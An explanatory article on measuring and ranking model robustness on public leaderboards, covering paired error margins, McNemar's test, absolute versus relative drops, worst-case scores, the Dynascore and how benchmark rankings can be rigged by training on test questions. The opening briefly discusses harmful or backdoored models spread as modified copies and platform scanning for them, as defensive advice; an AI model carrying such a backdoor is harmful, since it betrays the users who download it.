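People often download modified copies of well-known models from strangers, so an attacker could realistically spread a harmful model this way. In May 2025, one person's compressed copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had about 304,000 downloads, nearly as many as the original's 316,000. Suri and colleagues do not suggest that this copy was harmful.

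One proposal is to split a benchmark's data into three parts. Participants would see a small part but would not be allowed to train on it. The operator would use a second part to look for models that had trained on the public data anyway. The largest part would determine the scores and stay secret, except from trusted auditors. This would make it harder to push a bad model up the ranking, but it would not detect the harmful behaviour itself.

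For vote-based leaderboards, the group recommends verified accounts, limits on how often people can vote, and monitoring for coordinated voting. The official ranking would use only verified users' votes on a changing set of prompts, while visitors could try their own prompts on a separate leaderboard.

Suri and colleagues also propose measures that deal with harmful models more directly. Platforms could scan uploads for malware and backdoors, although the group says such measures are not foolproof. They could also make users' security reports more visible. On Hugging Face, a model's owner can close a report about it, and visitors then see the report only if they look through the closed ones. The group wants the site to show a prominent warning to anyone who views or downloads a model with reported security problems.

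## Comparing the two scores and ranking models

Once a platform has two trustworthy scores, someone still has to estimate how much of the difference between them is due to chance and decide how to rank the models.

Suppose a language model attempts 1,000 standard tasks and a modified version of each one. It scores 90% on the originals and 80% on the modified versions. Those percentages do not show how many individual answers changed, so the platform should also publish a table like this:

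| | Modified version right | Modified version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 770 | 130 | 900 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model lost 130 answers and gained 30, so its robustness gap is (130 − 30)/1,000, or 10 percentage points.

### The margin of error

Another 1,000 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different gap. If *l* is the share of answers lost, *g* the share gained and *N* the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

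√( (*l* + *g* − (*l* − *g*)²) / *N* )

The standard error here is √((0.13 + 0.03 − 0.01)/1,000), or 1.22 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 7.6 to 12.4 points.

If the two scores came from unrelated sets of 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/1,000), or 1.58 points, and the interval would run from 6.9 to 13.1. Pairing narrows the interval because a task that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared difficulty. The model failed both versions of 70 tasks, compared with about 20 expected if the failures were unrelated. Without pairing, the platform would need about 1,670 tasks in each set for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation for two models that answer the same questions, and it works just as well for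 one model on two versions of a task.

McNemar's test checks whether a gap could be due to chance. It leaves out the 840 tasks whose result stayed the same and uses only the 160 whose result changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, those 160 would not plausibly split into 130 losses and 30 gains. The test also works on small samples. In a 20-task example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes eight of another's errors and breaks one correct answer. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

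*TEMPER* (2026), which adds emotional language to maths problems, reports McNemar's test alongside an interval from resampling the problems 10,000 times. The two can disagree in borderline cases, where the drop is significant under McNemar's test but the interval touches zero.

### When the interval is too narrow

The formula assumes that the 1,000 pairs are independent. If they are ten variants of each of 100 templates, and a model always passes or fails all the variants of a template together, the test has only 100 independent items. The interval then runs from 2.4 to 17.6 points. Results on real variants are usually partly correlated. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

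The usual remedy is to resample whole templates or passages instead of single items, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. The paper also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Confidence intervals from those evaluations should therefore be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

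Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between a model's repeated answers to one question from the luck of which questions are in the test. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models with scores near 50% have to differ by this much for the difference to be significant:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
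| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

A platform that wants to measure small gaps should therefore run each version of a task several times. Making the model always choose its most probable answer is a poor substitute, because it changes the model's behaviour and, as Miller shows, can make scores vary more from question to question. Running the original tasks twice is a useful control. If 30 answers change from right to wrong between these two runs and 30 change from wrong to right, a similar number of changes on the modified tasks is weak evidence that the modification caused them.

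A gap that is not statistically significant may still exist. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 atmospheric science problems and on versions with new numbers or wording. No model had a significant gap after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers present this as a limit on how large the gap could be, not as proof that there is none. By Miller's formula, a test needs about 1,950 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points if 10% of a model's answers change between versions.

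Ranking models by their gaps requires still more data. If two models' gaps each have a standard error of 1.22 points and their errors are unrelated, the difference between the gaps has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. A table of 20 models also contains 190 pairs, and nine or ten of them would look significantly different by chance at the 5% level even if all the models were equal. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for these chance differences across every pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired analysis to several models at once.

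### Absolute and relative drops

Suppose Finch, the imaginary image classifier, has a rival called Wren:

| | Finch | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 91.0% | 70.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 43.0% | 30.0% |
| Absolute drop | 48.0 points | **40.0 points** |
| Relative drop | **52.7%** | 57.1% |

The relative drop is 1 − (modified score / standard score). Wren looks more robust by the absolute drop and Finch by the relative one. But Finch labels more photographs correctly both with and without an attack, so it is the better choice unless Wren has some other advantage.

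Comparing models by the absolute drop from standard to adversarial score favors weak models, since a model with a standard score of 30% cannot lose more than 30 points. Relative drops adjust for this, but they become unstable at low scores, where a fall from 4% to 2% counts as a 50% drop.

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports absolute and relative drops in score for 14 model configurations on rewritten maths problems. On one set, Grok 3 lost 7.11 points and Llama 4 Maverick lost 7.34, but Grok's relative drop was slightly larger, at 7.52% against 7.50%. These differences are too small to matter, but the two measures would rank the models in opposite orders. On another set, 13 of the 14 relative drops are smaller than the absolute ones. This is impossible if both are calculated from the same pair of scores, because dividing by a standard score below 100% makes the drop larger.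 The two columns probably use different baselines, which a reader could easily miss.

Guessing affects both measures. On a test with two options per question, a model that falls from 90% to 50% is doing no better than chance, but its relative drop is only 44%. The formula (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) corrects for guessing, where *p* is the score and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. In this example, the corrected score is 80% before the alteration and zero after it.

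Ran and colleagues used this correction to compare multiple-choice answers with answers that models had to compute. On the same problems, the corrected multiple-choice scores were 20 to 39 points higher, and 12 to 27 points higher after the group removed faulty answer keys. If a platform changed the answer format between its two tests, a difference of that size could look like a robustness gap.

### Average and worst-case scores

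A platform that makes several variants of each task can average the results, or it can give credit only when a model gets every variant right. RobustBench does the latter across its attacks. The two methods can give very different numbers. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each variant right, its average is always 90%, but its worst-case score depends on how many variants there are:

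| Variants per task | Right on every variant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

In practice, a model's errors on different variants of a task are rarely independent. With five variants and 90% accuracy on each, the worst-case score can range from 50% (if the model never fails more than one variant of a task) to 90% (if it fails all five variants of the same tasks). A worst-case score is hard to interpret unless the platform also reports the number of variants.

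An average score also hides how consistently a model answers each question. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) points out that an average of 50% could describe a model that always gets the same half of the questions right, or one that gets every question right half the time. Someone who needs dependable answers would much prefer the first model, and the worst-case score distinguishes the two.

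*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models with public weights solved a problem in every wording and in at least one. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93.4% of a sample of GSM8K problems right in their original wording, 38.2% right in every wording and 99.2% right in at least one. The paper gives the average number of variants per problem as 20.2 in one place and roughly 13 in another, which makes the 38.2% hard to interpret. A model with an independent 93.4% chance of solving each wording would get the original and all 13 variants right 38% of the time, but the original and all 20 variants right only 24% of the time.

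Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose far more correct answers than they gain. Much of this imbalance arises because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. On GSM8K, the gap between a model's worst and best scores suggests the opposite, since it is 61.0 points for Phi-4 and 88.4 for Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models.

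Faulty variants can lower a worst-case score far more than an average. If 2% of variants have a wrong or unclear answer, the average can fall by at most 2 points. But with 20 variants per task, about a third of the tasks would contain at least one faulty variant, and a model could fail all of those tasks even if it answered every valid variant correctly. *The Wording Effect* used language models to check its variants, and no human study confirmed their judgements. Its most harmful change, which made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, rewrites a problem as a series of smaller questions. In the published example, this change appears to turn a fact that the solver needs into a question, so Phi-4's reply that it lacked information may have been reasonable.

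One variant per problem revealed 30% of the problems on which a model's result changed, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%. A small number of carefully checked variants is therefore a sensible compromise. A platform can also require models to get a share of the variants right instead of all of them. *MERGE* (2025) does this for inference tests, and found that most models fell below their original accuracy when they had to get more than about half of the variants right.

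Some studies instead report a model's score under the single alteration that lowers it most, much like the 58.0% that Finch got under the more damaging of its two attacks. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does this within each of four groups of harmless changes, such as typing errors and extra punctuation. Averaged over the groups and six multiple-choice benchmarks, scores fell by 2.58 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.13 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 11.45 for Llama 3.1 8B.

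A single alteration changed the order of six models with public weights in 63% of cases. Some of this reordering is noise, because each model answered only once and a swap between any two neighbours counts as a new order. The correlation between the rankings before and after an alteration measures the effect better. Without worked examples in the prompt, it ranged from about 0.63 for the most disruptive kinds of padding to 0.91 for the mildest alterations.

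### How the Dynascore combines measures

Dynaboard ranked language models by the Dynascore, a single number that combined performance, speed, memory saved, fairness and robustness (the share of unchanged predictions). These measures have different units, so Ma and colleagues used an idea from economics to convert them into points of performance.

Suppose two models are equally useful, but one has 4 more points of accuracy and the other has 12 more points of robustness. Then 1 point of accuracy must be worth 3 of robustness. Nobody knows which models are equally useful, so the Dynascore starts by assuming that they all are. It sorts the models by performance and estimates the rate of exchange for a measure *M* from each neighbouring pair:

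rate(*M*) = average over *i* of |*M*(*xᵢ*) − *M*(*xᵢ₊₁*)| / |perf(*xᵢ*) − perf(*xᵢ₊₁*)|

Here *xᵢ* is the model in position *i*. If one model beats its neighbour on both measures, they cannot be equally useful, but the formula still uses the size of the differences as an estimate. The Dynascore is then a weighted sum of the converted measures:

Dynascore(*x*) = sum over *M* of *w_M* × *M*(*x*) / rate(*M*)

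The rate for performance itself is 1. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest equally.

In an example with three imaginary models and only two measures, robustness changes by 12 points and accuracy by 4 from Ash to Birch, a rate of 3 robustness points per accuracy point. From Birch to Cedar, both change by 6, a rate of 1. The average rate is 2, so the Dynascore divides each robustness score by 2.

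| | Accuracy | Robustness | Robustness ÷ 2 | Equal weights | 80% on accuracy | 20% on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60.0 | **78.0** | 42.0 |
| Birch | 86 | 72 | 36 | **61.0** | 76.0 | 46.0 |
| Cedar | 80 | 78 | 39 | 59.5 | 71.8 | **47.2** |

A model's rank depends on the weight given to each measure. Dynaboard let visitors set these weights and updated the ranking to match. In Ma and colleagues' sentiment analysis example, giving more weight to speed and memory moved FastText from last place to third, though DeBERTa stayed first.

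The winner can also change when a new model is submitted, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose someone submits a fourth model, Dogwood, with an accuracy of 79 and a robustness of 68. It is worse than Birch and Cedar on both measures and comes last. It is 1 point behind Cedar in accuracy and 10 behind in robustness, so this pair adds a rate of 10 and raises the average from 2 to 4.67. Robustness now counts for less, and with equal weights Ash beats Birch by 51.4 to 50.7.

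Weak entries had a large influence on Dynaboard's real scores too. Applying the formula to the published inference results gives a rate of about 6.5 points of robustness per point of F1, the performance measure. More than two-thirds of that comes from the two worst entries, FastText and the baseline that always gives the same answer, which were 30.86 points apart in robustness but only 1.12 apart in F1. At this rate, the combined score ranked models mostly by F1. DeBERTa's robustness score of 75.70 contributed only about 1.5 points to its Dynascore of 38.83, while its F1 contributed nearly 35.

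Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are rough starting points. They had a good reason to reject the common alternative, which measures how many standard deviations each score is from the average. On three of their four tasks, that method ranked T5, an accurate model that used a lot of memory, below a trivial baseline.

### The case for leaving the scores separate

A platform can publish the standard and modified scores separately so that readers can apply their own weights. Readers can't do this with only a combined score, because they can't recover the two scores from it. If one model scores higher on both, readers don't need weights to choose it. If each model scores higher on one, the right choice depends on how often the user expects modified inputs and how much harm a failure would do, which the platform cannot know. A spam filter faces constant attacks, while a program that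 sorts family photos probably faces none.

Many visitors will still want a ranked list. The platform can sort models by modified score, with the standard score beside it and a button to reverse the order, without deciding how to weight one score against the other. Sorting by the gap between the two scores would be a mistake, because a model that gets everything wrong has a gap of zero.

### How many subjects it takes to rig a ranking

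Most platforms also have to combine scores from several subjects or kinds of task, and some ways of combining them are easier to manipulate than others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as an election, with subjects as voters and models as candidates. A developer who trains a model on a subject's test questions in effect bribes one voter. The paper calculates how many subjects each model's developer would have to bribe to put the model in first place.

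They used the scores of 22 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and compared four ways of combining them:

| Ranking rule | What a model needs to come first | Median number of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The highest average score | 16 |
| Median | The highest middle score | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | To equal or beat each rival on at least half the subjects | 29 |
| Mean win rate | The highest average share of models equalled or beaten | 44.5 |

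The mean is easy to manipulate because a large gain on one subject can make up for small deficits on many others. For example, a model that averages 50% across 57 subjects when the leader averages 70% is 57 × 20 = 1,140 points behind in total. If training on the test questions raises the model's score on a subject from 30% to 100%, it gains 70 points, so doing this for 17 subjects is enough to overtake the leader.

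The mean win rate does not reflect how far ahead a model is on a subject. Suppose the leader equals or beats 95% of the models on an average subject and the challenger 40%. Over 57 subjects, the challenger is 57 × 55 = 3,135 points behind. Coming first on a typical subject would raise the challenger's total by 60 points and lower the leader's by at most 4.5, because the leader would fall behind at most one more model out of 22. The challenger would therefore have to come first on about 49 subjects to catch up.

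Results were similar on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. Among 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks using the mean and 22 using the mean win rate. Part of the difference arises because weak models have a lot of room to improve on a few subjects. Gordienko and colleagues adjusted for this on a scale where higher means harder to rig. The mean then scored 0.57 on MMLU and 0.81 on BIG-Bench Hard, while the mean win rate scored 0.90 and 0.92.

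The calculation assumes that training on a subject always produces a perfect score, never harms the model's other results and leaves its rivals' scores unchanged. But leaked questions may help only partly, and several developers may cheat at once. The count also treats each subject as a separate effort. MMLU's subjects are public and people usually download them together, so a model that has trained on one may well have trained on all 57, in which case no ranking rule would help.

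Mean win rate, like the Dynascore, can change the order of two models when a third joins, and it can turn tiny differences in score into large differences in rank. For these reasons, HELM, the Stanford project whose MMLU results the study used, switched to the mean score for a 2025 leaderboard. A platform could reasonably keep the mean but also publish the win rate, and investigate any model that ranks much higher on one than on the other.

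Likewise, if a platform averages scores on modified tasks over ten kinds of alteration, a developer can raise the average a lot by training the model on the two or three kinds it handles worst. Publishing the score for each kind makes this easy to spot.

### Reading a published pair of scores

1. Check that both scores come from the same version of the model, with the same harness, answer format and reasoning setting, and that each modified task has an original in the standard set.
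2. Find out whether the alterations targeted this model, another model or none in particular.
3. Look for the numbers of answers lost and gained, and calculate the interval. If the platform gives only the percentages, you can still set limits. For scores of 90% and 80% on 1,000 independent pairs, the margin must be between 1.9 and 3.3 points either way. Related variants make it wider, and no such interval covers the luck of choosing the best of many submissions.
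4. Check whether the modified score is an average, the result of the single worst alteration, or the share of tasks that survived every alteration. For the last two, find the number of alterations and who checked them.
5. Compare the models' modified scores before their gaps, and look at refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers separately if the platform reports them.
6. If the ranking uses a combined score, recalculate it with weights that suit your own use. If the winner changes, choose from the separate scores instead.
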